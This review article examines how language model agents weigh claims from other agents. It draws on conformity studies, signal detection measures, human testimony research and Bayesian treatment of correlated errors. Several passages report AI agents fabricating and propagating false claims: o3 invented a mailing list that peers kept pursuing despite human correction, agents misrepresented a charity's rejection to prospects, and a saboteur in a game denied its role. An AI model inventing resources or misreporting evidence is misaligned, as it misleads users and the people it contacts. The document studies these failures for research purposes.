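# Epistemic vigilance in language model agents that rely on other agents' claims

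## What it means for an AI agent to rely on other agents' claims

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the abilities that let people guard against misinformation while learning from others. Researchers now ask whether AI agents have anything comparable, because these agents increasingly act on other agents' claims.

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and produces text. A language model agent is a language model that can also take actions. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that *Agents of Chaos* examines, connects a model to tools, a scheduler, messaging channels and a memory that lasts between sessions. The model reads any new input, takes an action such as editing a file or answering an email, and reads the result.

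Some of what an agent receives is testimony, meaning a claim that someone else offers as true and that the hearer has not established for itself. People depend on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts because, as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out, no individual has the time or capacity to master every subject. An agent could often redo a colleague's search or reread the colleague's files, but then there would be little point in having the colleague.

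### How claims pass between agents

The simplest arrangement is delegation. According to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, the company's programming product Claude Code hands parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of the model that work in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. The team wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a helper could not pass off a broken proof as a finished one. Most reports come with no such check. When a helper writes that it went through a customer's records and found no earlier complaint, the coordinating agent has little more than that sentence to go on.

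Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, isolated a single handoff of this sort. An upstream agent drafts an answer, and a downstream agent gives the final answer after receiving the draft and evidence of its own, such as retrieved passages or a database's structure. Correct drafts helped. But across 25 pairings of model and benchmark, downstream agents given a draft got wrong 297 of the 2,667 questions that they answered correctly without one, about 11%. In the worst pairing, the share was 32%. The draft was wrong in nearly all of these cases. The researchers audited 82 of them, and in 77 the final answer was the draft's wrong answer. The agents had therefore adopted the draft's specific claim, since a message that merely distracted them would have led to a variety of wrong answers.

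In debate, review and voting, several agents answer the same question, see one another's answers and then settle on a final one. The group is meant to catch mistakes that a single model would miss. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) describes how this can fail when a model answers correctly, sees three peers disagree, and revises its answer to match theirs. (A peer, here and below, is another AI agent whose answer, report or advice an agent sees before it decides.) Unlike a coordinator, a debater has usually attempted the question already, so it has to choose between its own answer and a peer's. It can also consider how many peers support each answer, which may help or mislead it.

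Agents may also take advice from agents with different owners. Such agents already meet on social platforms and shared channels, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) expects much more contact of this kind in codebases and markets. In its assessment, agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but have trouble when the other is a long-lived peer with its own goals and no clear rank. Within a team, the main worry about a report is honest error, but a buyer's agent that asks a seller's agent whether a part will fit also has to consider the seller's interest in making the sale.

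### One false claim in a group of four agents

The AI Village is a public experiment by the research initiative AI Digest. It gives models from several developers their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* is named after the goal announced on 15 May 2025, which required the agents to find guests.

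AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3, an OpenAI model, referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. o3 then told Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, even though several people repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 finally tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents' own addresses and the helpdesk's.

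Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, put the time lost at more than eight hours for every agent. Only a party was at stake, but if the invented item had been a supplier's bank details, the same sequence of events could have ended in a payment.

The claim seemed better supported as it spread. The other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and record them in memory as facts. An agent that reads its memory in a later session finds the claim without a record of how it learned it. The empty file had a name that fitted the story. After a day or two, memory notes, a file and a search by four agents all seemed to be evidence of a list, though they all originated from one sentence by o3.

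This anecdote involves models that are now old. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, warns against generalising from it, and adds that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. Better models make fewer false claims, but they don't necessarily handle them well. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a later Village project in which the agents offered charities a tool for checking benefit eligibility. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful, saved a note in memory to include that evidence in all future outreach, and eventually told prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

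### Vigilance, and some things it is not

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposed that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. For an AI agent, epistemic vigilance is the ability to judge both the source and the content of a message in order to accept sound claims and reject unsound ones.

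Judging the source means asking whether the informant is competent, meaning it has real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information. Judging the content means asking whether the claim is believable regardless of who makes it, mostly by checking whether it coheres with what the hearer already knows. A few kinds of content require no trust in the source. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who presents it, so an agent can check proofs from 999 helpers with Lean instead of trusting the helpers.

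Judging either the source or the content of the claim might have stopped the hunt for the mailing list. The source, o3, had already invented a phone and a budget for the event. As for the content, the file was empty, and the people in the chat who were in a position to know said it always had been.

Understanding a message and accepting it are separate steps. Sperber and colleagues make this distinction for people, who can understand exactly what a speaker wants them to think without coming to think it. Acceptance is harder to define for language models, since philosophers dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs at all. Marchal and colleagues set that dispute aside and look at what the systems do, as experimenters generally do. In this sense, an agent accepts a claim when it answers or acts as if the claim were true, for example by changing its answer, sending an email or writing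 the claim into memory without a caveat. An agent can read the evidence correctly and still accept a false claim. In one of the cases that Gong and colleagues print, the downstream agent cites the correct evidence but gives its peer's wrong answer.

Vigilance is also different from distrust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust, and a vigilant hearer may end up believing most of what she hears. An agent that rejected everything would never accept a falsehood, but it would also lose correct information. When Gong and colleagues removed correct upstream messages, accuracy fell by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points. Suspicion can also produce false claims. The Village agents played a game in which some of them were secret saboteurs who had to hide references to eggs in shared code. An agent running a DeepSeek model read the spacing in some badly indented code by GPT-5 as a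 coded egg signature and said so. The group voted GPT-5 out, though Kozobarich found no pattern in the spacing.

The last distinction is between sycophancy and conformity. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, even when that party is wrong, and most research on it studies agreement with human users. Conformity is changing an answer to match peers, which is not an error in itself, since the peers may be right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) keep the two apart in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. The distinction matters in practice because a user is usually entitled to direct the agent, so some deference to users is part of the job, while another agent's answer counts only as evidence. The terms are not always used this precisely. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" for the spread of the mailing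 list, but the parties were peers, so "conformity" would be the narrower word.

### Two errors and three pairs of measures

An agent can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one, and sometimes a group does both at once. In the same sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in a progress update that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs. After Sonnet flatly denied it, other agents began to doubt the logs, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information.

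Experimenters measure the two errors by asking a model each question twice, first alone and then with other parties' claims in view. They then sort the questions by whether the model's first answer was right. If it was, any claim that contradicts it is false. If it was wrong, the experimenters can have the other parties assert the correct answer, so that the contradicting claim is true. This design yields three pairs of measures.

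| Measure | First answer | What the others assert | What the experimenter counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision | correct | a wrong answer | final answer is wrong |
| Resistance | correct | a wrong answer | model keeps its answer |
| F | correct | a wrong answer | model adopts the asserted answer |
| Beneficial revision | wrong | the correct answer | final answer is correct |
| Receptivity | wrong | the correct answer | model switches to it |
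| H | wrong | the correct answer | model adopts the asserted answer |

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, define the first pair formally. If t is the true answer, a₀ the model's first answer and a_f its final one, the harmful revision rate is P(a_f ≠ t | a₀ = t), the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong. The beneficial revision rate is P(a_f = t | a₀ ≠ t), the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct. They also compute both rates for groups of peers who disagree among themselves, which the table omits. Hussain and Nielbo's terms, resistance and receptivity, apply to a model that faces a unanimous group.

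The pairs overlap despite their different names. When the peers are the same, resistance is the share of correct answers that remain after harmful revision, and receptivity is the same as beneficial revision. F is slightly smaller than the harmful revision rate because a model under pressure sometimes switches to a third answer or declines to answer. These cases made up 2 to 9% of the questions in Hussain and Nielbo's data.

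In each pair, one number alone tells you little. For example, an agent that never changes its mind has perfect resistance. The third pair, discrimination and readiness to concede, combines H and F. Discrimination measures how well the agent tells true claims from false ones, and readiness to concede measures how easily it gives way in general, whereas H and F each reflect both.

The method comes from signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Suppose that each contrary claim produces some degree of conviction that the claim is right, and that the agent yields whenever conviction passes a threshold λ. Conviction varies from question to question along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centres on 0 when the claim is false and on some higher value, d', when it is true. Let z be the inverse of the normal distribution function, so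 that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.20) = −0.84. Then z(F) = −λ and z(H) = d' − λ. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

This is discrimination. It is zero when the agent yields to true and false claims equally often. Readiness to concede is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves, λ − d'/2, which works out as:

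c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A negative c means that the agent yields easily, and a positive c means that it is reluctant to yield at all.

Basta and colleagues apply these formulas to pressure from users and acknowledge limits on what d' can establish. H and F come from different questions, the ones the model got wrong and the ones it got right, and these may differ in difficulty. They also assume, but did not test, that the two curves have equal spread. Both estimates become unreliable when a model nearly always or nearly never yields.

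### A worked example

An agent might yield to 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Its operator, worried about how often it yields to false claims, adds a warning to its instructions that other agents may be wrong and that it should be careful. The agent now yields to 50% of true claims and 20% of false ones. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an agent that yields to false claims less often but still yields to true claims as often as before.

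| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After the warning | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| A more discriminating agent | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |

The warning makes the agent less likely to accept claims, whether true or false, but no better at telling them apart. Its acceptance of false claims falls from 50% to 20%, so resistance rises from 50% to 80%, assuming the agent never gives a third answer. Receptivity drops from 80% to 50%, and d' is unchanged. An evaluation that tested only false claims would miss this drop and make the warning look like a success.

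The warning might still be worth having, depending on how often the agent's peers are right. If the peers are right in 80 of 100 disagreements and the agent is right in the other 20, the agent without the warning rejects 16 true claims and accepts 10 false ones, making 26 errors. With the warning, it rejects 40 true claims and accepts 4 false ones, making 44 errors. If the peers are right in only 20 of the 100, the agent makes 26 errors with the warning and 44 without it. The more discriminating agent makes 20 errors in both settings, so its operator does not need to know in advance which setting it is in.

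## What research on people shows about weighing testimony

People also have to act on claims without knowing how often the speakers are right. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much listeners check what they are told, and about whether testimony stays useful because listeners check it or because speakers are honest.

### Why hearers would need to calibrate their trust

Sperber and colleagues think honest mistakes give hearers little reason for vigilance. Other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so if mistakes were the only risk, a hearer might do well to believe everyone. The greater risk comes from speakers' interests. A hearer normally wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the hearer and does best with whichever message produces it. That message is often true, as when parents teach their own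 children. But two people's interests rarely match exactly, and a speaker sometimes gains by misleading.

Sperber and colleagues also make an evolutionary argument. If listening had harmed hearers more than it helped them, they would have stopped listening, and speakers would have had no reason to keep talking. Since people talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that hearers adjust their trust well enough that communication benefits both sides on average. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone is watching everyone else a little. An average benefit doesn't guarantee that any particular belief is true. Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, had already argued that many of the beliefs people pick up from others are probably false, even when communication is functioning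 properly.

This is an inference from the survival of communication. It would fail if something other than hearers' vigilance kept most speakers honest.

### Judging speakers, claims and arguments

A speaker's competence and benevolence depend on the circumstances. For example, you might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Working this out each time takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the person. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues cite, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they saw for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently judge trustworthiness very quickly, but the experiment could not show whether their judgments were accurate, because it did not measure how trustworthy the people in the pictures were.

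No hearer can check a new claim for coherence with everything she knows, and Sperber and colleagues suggest that she doesn't need to. Understanding a remark already brings related beliefs to mind, and the inferences she draws from them may reveal a contradiction. Her response then depends on how far she trusts the speaker and how firmly she holds the belief. She rejects a report from a drunk in the street that there is a white elephant around the corner, but she corrects her guess when a man she took to be in his early twenties says he is 29. The choice is harder when a trusted friend contradicts something she is fairly sure of, for example by saying that Gil, whom she believes to be a doctor, is only 22. She must then lower her confidence in either the friend or her own belief, and the contradiction doesn't show which. A coherence check also misses any falsehood that fits what the hearer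 already believes, as the empty file did in the AI Village's search for a mailing list.

A speaker who expects to be doubted can offer an argument instead of asking for trust. In one example, Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. If Andy accepts that the visits took place, he can judge for himself what they suggest, without deferring to Barbara's opinion.

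Sperber and colleagues think that reasoning exists mainly so that speakers can persuade and hearers can avoid being persuaded too easily. This would explain why people look mainly for support for their own views. The habit is bad for someone reasoning alone, but it can help a group whose members disagree and want the right answer, because each member argues for one view and examines the others. When the members already agree, nobody examines the shared view, and they tend to adopt more extreme versions of it.

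### Whether people believe by default

An older tradition treats trust as the default. Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that God gave people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge likewise argued in 1993 that a hearer is entitled to accept an intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Reductionists reply that testimony gives knowledge only when the hearer has other grounds for accepting it, from her own perception or inference.

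Reid and Burge made claims about what hearers are entitled to believe. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested whether people in fact believe first and check later. It compared two accounts. On Descartes's account, the mind first understands a statement and then decides whether it is true. On Spinoza's, understanding a statement includes believing it, and rejecting it takes a further step. Both accounts predict the same result if the process finishes, so the researchers interrupted it.

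The researchers told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words and showed them 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. After most statements, the screen showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to say which statements had been true.

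| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False statements correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |

Interrupting students made them worse at remembering which statements were false but not which were true, as Spinoza's account predicts. A general habit of guessing "true" would not easily explain this result, because when students wrongly said they had seen a new statement before, they more often called it false than true.

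But learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this caused the effect. They showed 20 students photographs of people, each with a statement marked true or false. Some statements were informative when false, as learning that a person doesn't own a television tells you something about them. Others, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", were uninformative when false. Interruption impaired memory for falsehood only with the uninformative statements. Sperber and colleagues interpret this in terms of relevance, arguing that people don't spend effort on rejecting a claim when nothing follows from its being false.

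In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues asked 16 students to recognise words immediately after reading a statement. After reading that someone expects things to turn out for the best, students recognise "optimist" faster if they take the statement to be true. They recognised such words in an average of 626 milliseconds after statements marked true, 721 after statements marked false, and 698 after statements whose truth they did not yet know. If understanding a statement meant believing it, the last figure should have been close to the first.

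These experiments were small, and some of Gilbert's comparisons only approached statistical significance. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi study with a preregistered design and varied how plausible the statements were. Participants showed no bias towards "true" for implausible statements, which they seemed to encode as false from the start. The dispute continues, and *Belief*, a defence of Spinoza's account, points out that people go on to use what they accepted under load as premises in further reasoning, as they do with beliefs.

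After Vorms and colleagues' result, the claim that people at first accept everything they understand seems hard to maintain. People may well have a milder tendency to accept what they are told. Sperber and colleagues allow for this and think it would be reasonable, since most communication is honest. They add that people who start checking only when circumstances call for it must already be monitoring those circumstances. In signal detection terms, default trust concerns how readily a hearer accepts claims, and a hearer who accepts them readily may still discriminate between them well or badly. The plausibility result bears on discrimination because it suggests that people sort some claims by content very early.

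### Poor lie detectors and honest speakers

A more damaging objection is that people, even if they watch for deception, are not good at spotting it. Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, puts the average accuracy of lie detection at about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. One reason is that liars give little away. Of 46 studies that tested whether liars look away more than truth-tellers, 35 found no relationship, six found that liars look away less, and five found that they look away more. Yet in a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars avert their gaze. Practice doesn't seem to help much, even for police officers. Michaelian favours the communication researcher Timothy Levine's explanation that most people lie seamlessly and a few lie so badly that anyone can tell. On this account, accuracy is slightly above chance because of the bad liars, and hearers' skill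 contributes little.

People lean towards belief, which the 54% accuracy figure doesn't show. In a 2006 review that Michaelian also cites, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, which means they believed 53% of the lies. If believing counts as yielding, these rates give a rough d' of 0.20 and a c of −0.18. The imaginary agent in the earlier worked example, which accepted half of all false claims, had a d' of 0.84.

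Such weak discrimination makes default trust look sensible. If nine statements in ten were honest, a hearer who judged at the laboratory rates would be right about 60% of the time, while one who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. (People in these experiments know that some of the speakers are lying, so they are probably more suspicious than usual.)

Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. Lying is harder than telling the truth, because the liar has to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth and watch how the hearer reacts. Most people also feel bad about lying, and people may stop listening to those who are found out. Hearers help only occasionally, by deliberately scrutinizing someone who behaves oddly.

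Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replied that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. On this view, a low rate of lying doesn't show that vigilance is useless, since people seldom lie when they have little to gain from it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian counts only detection at the moment of speaking, and treats the later discovery of a lie, through physical evidence or another witness, as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. If vigilance also includes finding out afterwards, remembering who lied and no longer listening to them, some of the deterrents on Michaelian's list depend on vigilant hearers, though the effort and discomfort of lying do not, at least not directly. Nobody has measured how much each deterrent contributes to honesty, so the exchange doesn't settle how honest people would be if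 hearers never checked.

Michaelian's evidence is about honesty, and he explicitly sets aside vigilance towards competence. Shieber's *An Idle and Most False Imposition* extends the criticism to vigilance towards both honesty and competence. Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance is epistemic, in the sense of responding reliably to truth or evidence. Someone can keep an estimate of a source's reliability even if the estimate is inaccurate. This distinction is close to the one between discrimination and readiness to concede, because a person can be suspicious often without being suspicious of the right claims.

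### What people do with a known record or motive

Hearers seem more capable in studies of children than in studies of lie detection, mainly because the experimenters tell the children things that lie detectors have to guess. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested children aged three to five with puppets. In the first study, the experimenters described one puppet as kind and another as mean, and even three-year-olds preferred the kind one's testimony. In the second, they described a puppet as a liar who always tells lies. Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over inferred that the opposite of what it said was true. In the third, a mean puppet did not want the child to find a sweet. At around four, children began to recognise that it would lie about the hiding place,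 and they kept improving over the next two years. Children therefore prefer kind informants before they understand what a liar is trying to do. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, attribute young children's failure to notice deception to a trusting stance that supports learning through speech, which partly supports Reid's view.

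Children also track accuracy. In experiments by Clément and colleagues that Michaelian describes, one puppet always gave the right answer and another gave strange ones. Four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer the accurate puppet's testimony but trusted what they had seen when that puppet contradicted it. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini and colleagues tested finer differences in accuracy. Two people named familiar objects, one more accurately than the other, and then gave conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds sided with the more accurate person in every condition, including one where the two had been right 75% and 25% of the time. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no mistakes.

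Michaelian objects that these studies don't show that children can spot an unreliable speaker without first being told or shown who is unreliable. That is correct, but the studies do show that by about age four, children make good use of a speaker's track record once they know it.

Adults often give too little weight to advice. In a typical experiment, a person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure the weight of advice by dividing how far the person moves toward the adviser's estimate by the distance between the two initial estimates. Someone who dates a treaty to 1800, hears 1850 and settles on 1815 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found weights of about that size when they asked people to date historical events. If the adviser is as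 well informed as the person and makes independent errors, a weight of 0.5 would usually give more accurate answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people underweight advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. They also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

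An adviser's motives matter as well as their accuracy. Kerem Oktar and colleagues built a Bayesian model of a hearer who treats advice as something the adviser chose to say. The adviser in the model cares partly about the hearer's welfare and partly about their own gain. The hearer considers what the adviser would have said if the advice were good and if it were bad, and updates accordingly. If a real estate agent on commission would recommend a house in either case, the recommendation carries almost no information, and the hearer learns more from a friend with nothing at stake. People in the experiments broadly followed the model, discounting advice more when the adviser stood to profit from it and less when the adviser seemed to have their interests at heart. They did much better than people do at judging videotaped strangers, plausibly because they knew what the adviser stood to gain.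 Researchers have since given similar cases to language models, and those results belong with the other diagnostic tests.

### Unanimous majorities and a single dissenter

Most tests that expose a language model to peers who give wrong answers derive from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Asch put one real participant in a room with several confederates and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People answering alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer, and participants went along with them 36.8% of the time, according to Asch's 1955 article *Opinions and Social Pressure*. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the confederates' wrong answers.

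A single opponent had almost no effect, two produced errors on 13.6% of the critical rounds, and three produced errors on 31.8%. Adding more people beyond three made little difference. When one other person broke the unanimity by giving correct answers, participants erred about a quarter as often. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to 9%. Such a dissenter didn't support the right answer, so participants must have gained something else, perhaps permission to disagree or evidence that the group could be mistaken.

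Some participants told Asch afterwards that they had thought the majority was right, while others said they had known it was wrong but went along because they did not want to stand out. The majority was wrong on every critical round, so Asch measured how often people resisted a wrong majority, which was about 63% of the time, and not how often they accept a correct one. The results therefore cannot show how well people tell the two apart. Together with the research on advice, they are evidence against treating people as simply gullible or simply stubborn, since people sometimes give way to a unanimous group on a question they can answer by looking, yet cling to their own guess about a date when a well-informed adviser offers another.

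Sperber and colleagues point out that agreement among many people is good evidence only if they reached their views separately. People often rely on each other instead. A claim can spread from one source through a chain of people who each trust the previous one, and confidence in it ought to fall as the chain gets longer. Some claims circulate with no identifiable source, and people accept them because others do. Sperber and colleagues suspect that people notice shared origins when they are obvious in a face-to-face conversation but overlook them on a larger scale, so undeserved reputations can spread through a whole population. Working out how much several dependent reports should count is a problem for probability theory.

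### Conditions that human vigilance relies on

In principle, an agent can check a stranger's claim for coherence or follow a stranger's argument, because both require only the message and some knowledge of the subject. To judge a source, people draw on circumstances they rarely have to think about.

Judging a source by its record requires the source to have a lasting identity. The four-year-olds in Pasquini's study could use a record because the same two people came back. A subagent typically exists for one job, and the next job gets a fresh copy. A record kept for the underlying model could help in choosing between models, but it could not distinguish one helper from another among 999 copies. Records are more useful for agents with lasting names, like those in the AI Village, although a developer can replace the model behind a name overnight.

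Hearers also have to remember who said what. Michaelian describes people's memory for sources as generally poor, though Shieber quotes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's view that suspicious information makes a source's unreliability easier to recall. Software could do far better, since a log can record the author of every message. Agents often fail to use this advantage, as when the Village agents saved o3's claim without its source.

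When people can lose their reputations, hearers can use reputation to judge a speaker, and speakers have a reason to be careful. An operator can recreate the first effect by scoring agents and sharing the scores, but the second is harder to reproduce because a copy of a model that ends with its job won't meet the same hearers again. Its developer has a reputation, and training can make a model more honest before it is deployed, but neither works the way the prospect of meeting the same hearer again does. It is also doubtful that the other restraints Michaelian lists apply to models. A person who invents a mailing list has to keep the story straight and may feel uneasy about it. A language model uses about as much computation on each word of a false sentence as on each word of a true one, and an agent like o3 may not register that it has invented anything.

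The condition that agents most clearly lack is being harmed by their own errors. Checking a claim takes effort, and people have reason to make that effort because they usually suffer for believing something false. Someone who pays a fraudster's invoice loses money and tends to remember it. When an agent pays one, its operator loses the money, and the agent will treat the next invoice the same way unless someone records the mistake or trains the agent on it.

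## Theory of how much a peer's report should count

Probability theory specifies exactly how much a report should change a hearer's beliefs, as long as the hearer knows how reliable the speakers are and whether they got their information independently. An agent seldom knows either, so much of the theory is about how it could find out.

### One report

The standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence is Bayes' rule. For a claim that someone reports as true, it is:

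odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a speaker would make the same claim whether or not it was true, like the estate agent on commission, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the listener's belief.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that an agent is 90% sure of A, so its odds on A are 9 to 1. A peer that is right 80% of the time says B. The peer would say B 20% of the time if A were correct and 80% of the time if B were correct, so the agent multiplies its odds on A by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The odds fall to 2.25 to 1, so the agent should keep its answer but be only 69% sure of it.

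This assumes that the agent is right nine times out of ten when it is 90% sure. If it is right only six times out of ten, it should have started with odds of 1.5. The same report should then lower its confidence to 27%, and it should switch to B.

A general warning about peers leads an agent to give less weight to every report alike. To better distinguish reliable reports from unreliable ones, the agent has to weight reports differently, which requires knowing something about the particular peer and where its claim came from.

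### Several reports that agree

Suppose that four such peers all say B. If they err independently, the agent multiplies its odds by 1/4 four times. This gives odds of 9/256, or a probability of about 3%, so the agent should switch. But if one peer worked out the answer and the other three copied it, the copies would have said B whenever the first peer did, whether or not B was correct. Their reports therefore have a ratio of 1, and the agent should stay at 69%, even though it has received the same four messages.

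Most real cases fall in between. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) models them with a hidden source that may be wrong and several reports, each of which may garble the source. If the four peers all read one document that gives the right answer 87.5% of the time, and each peer misreads it 10% of the time, then each peer alone is still right 80% of the time.

| Number of peers saying B | Agent's confidence in A if they err independently | If they all read one document | If they are copies |
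|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 69% |
| 3 | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| 4 | 3% | 56% | 69% |

The second reader is useful because it makes a misreading less likely. Readers after that add almost nothing, and a thousand more would leave the agent at 56%, since none of them can tell it whether the document is right. A peer that paraphrases another peer's reading doesn't even help with misreadings.

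An agent that ignores the shared origin of reports will become too confident. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after attacks in which one party poses as many, simulated hearers who received more and more reports based on a single piece of evidence. The hearer that assumed the reports were independent became steadily more overconfident, while the one that accounted for their common origin stayed well calibrated.

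### Why models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so a question that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Mixing models from different developers seems to help less than one would expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. Models from the same developer agreed more often when they erred. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of this last effect, because a wrong key makes two good models appear to share an error when both are right.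 One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so anyone who consulted both for diversity would in effect have consulted only one peer.

Shared errors matter especially when there are more than two options. With four options, a peer that is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly names each wrong answer less than 7% of the time, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 12. If every peer that errs picks the same tempting option, the ratio for that option is only 4, and agreement between peers adds much less evidence than it appears to.

 

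*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because the paper measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

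Shared errors also weaken majority voting. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that answer correctly when each of N agents is right with probability p and their correctness has an average correlation of ρ:

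variance = (p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. N correlated agents are therefore worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.39, nine agents are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about 2.2 independent votes in a real panel of nine models, and argues that no scheme for weighting the votes could raise that to three.

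A peer may also make errors that the hearer is already inclined to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when they already find the wrong answer plausible. Peers built on the same model as the hearer seem likely to make such errors. Still, two copies of a model that consult different databases can give largely independent evidence if the likely mistakes are in the data rather than in how the model reads it.

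### Learning reliability from a track record

The 80% in these examples has to come from somewhere. If an agent can find out which of a peer's past answers were right, it can count them. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, worked out a method for online trading that applies equally well to answers. The hearer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r right answers and s wrong ones, each value of p has a weight proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s, and the average works out as:

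expected reliability = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

A peer with four right answers and one wrong one has an estimated reliability of 5/7, or 71%. This is lower than the raw 80% because five answers are not much evidence. With 40 right and 10 wrong, the estimate would be 79%. If the peer with the shorter record contradicts an agent that is 90% sure, the agent's confidence should drop to 78%.

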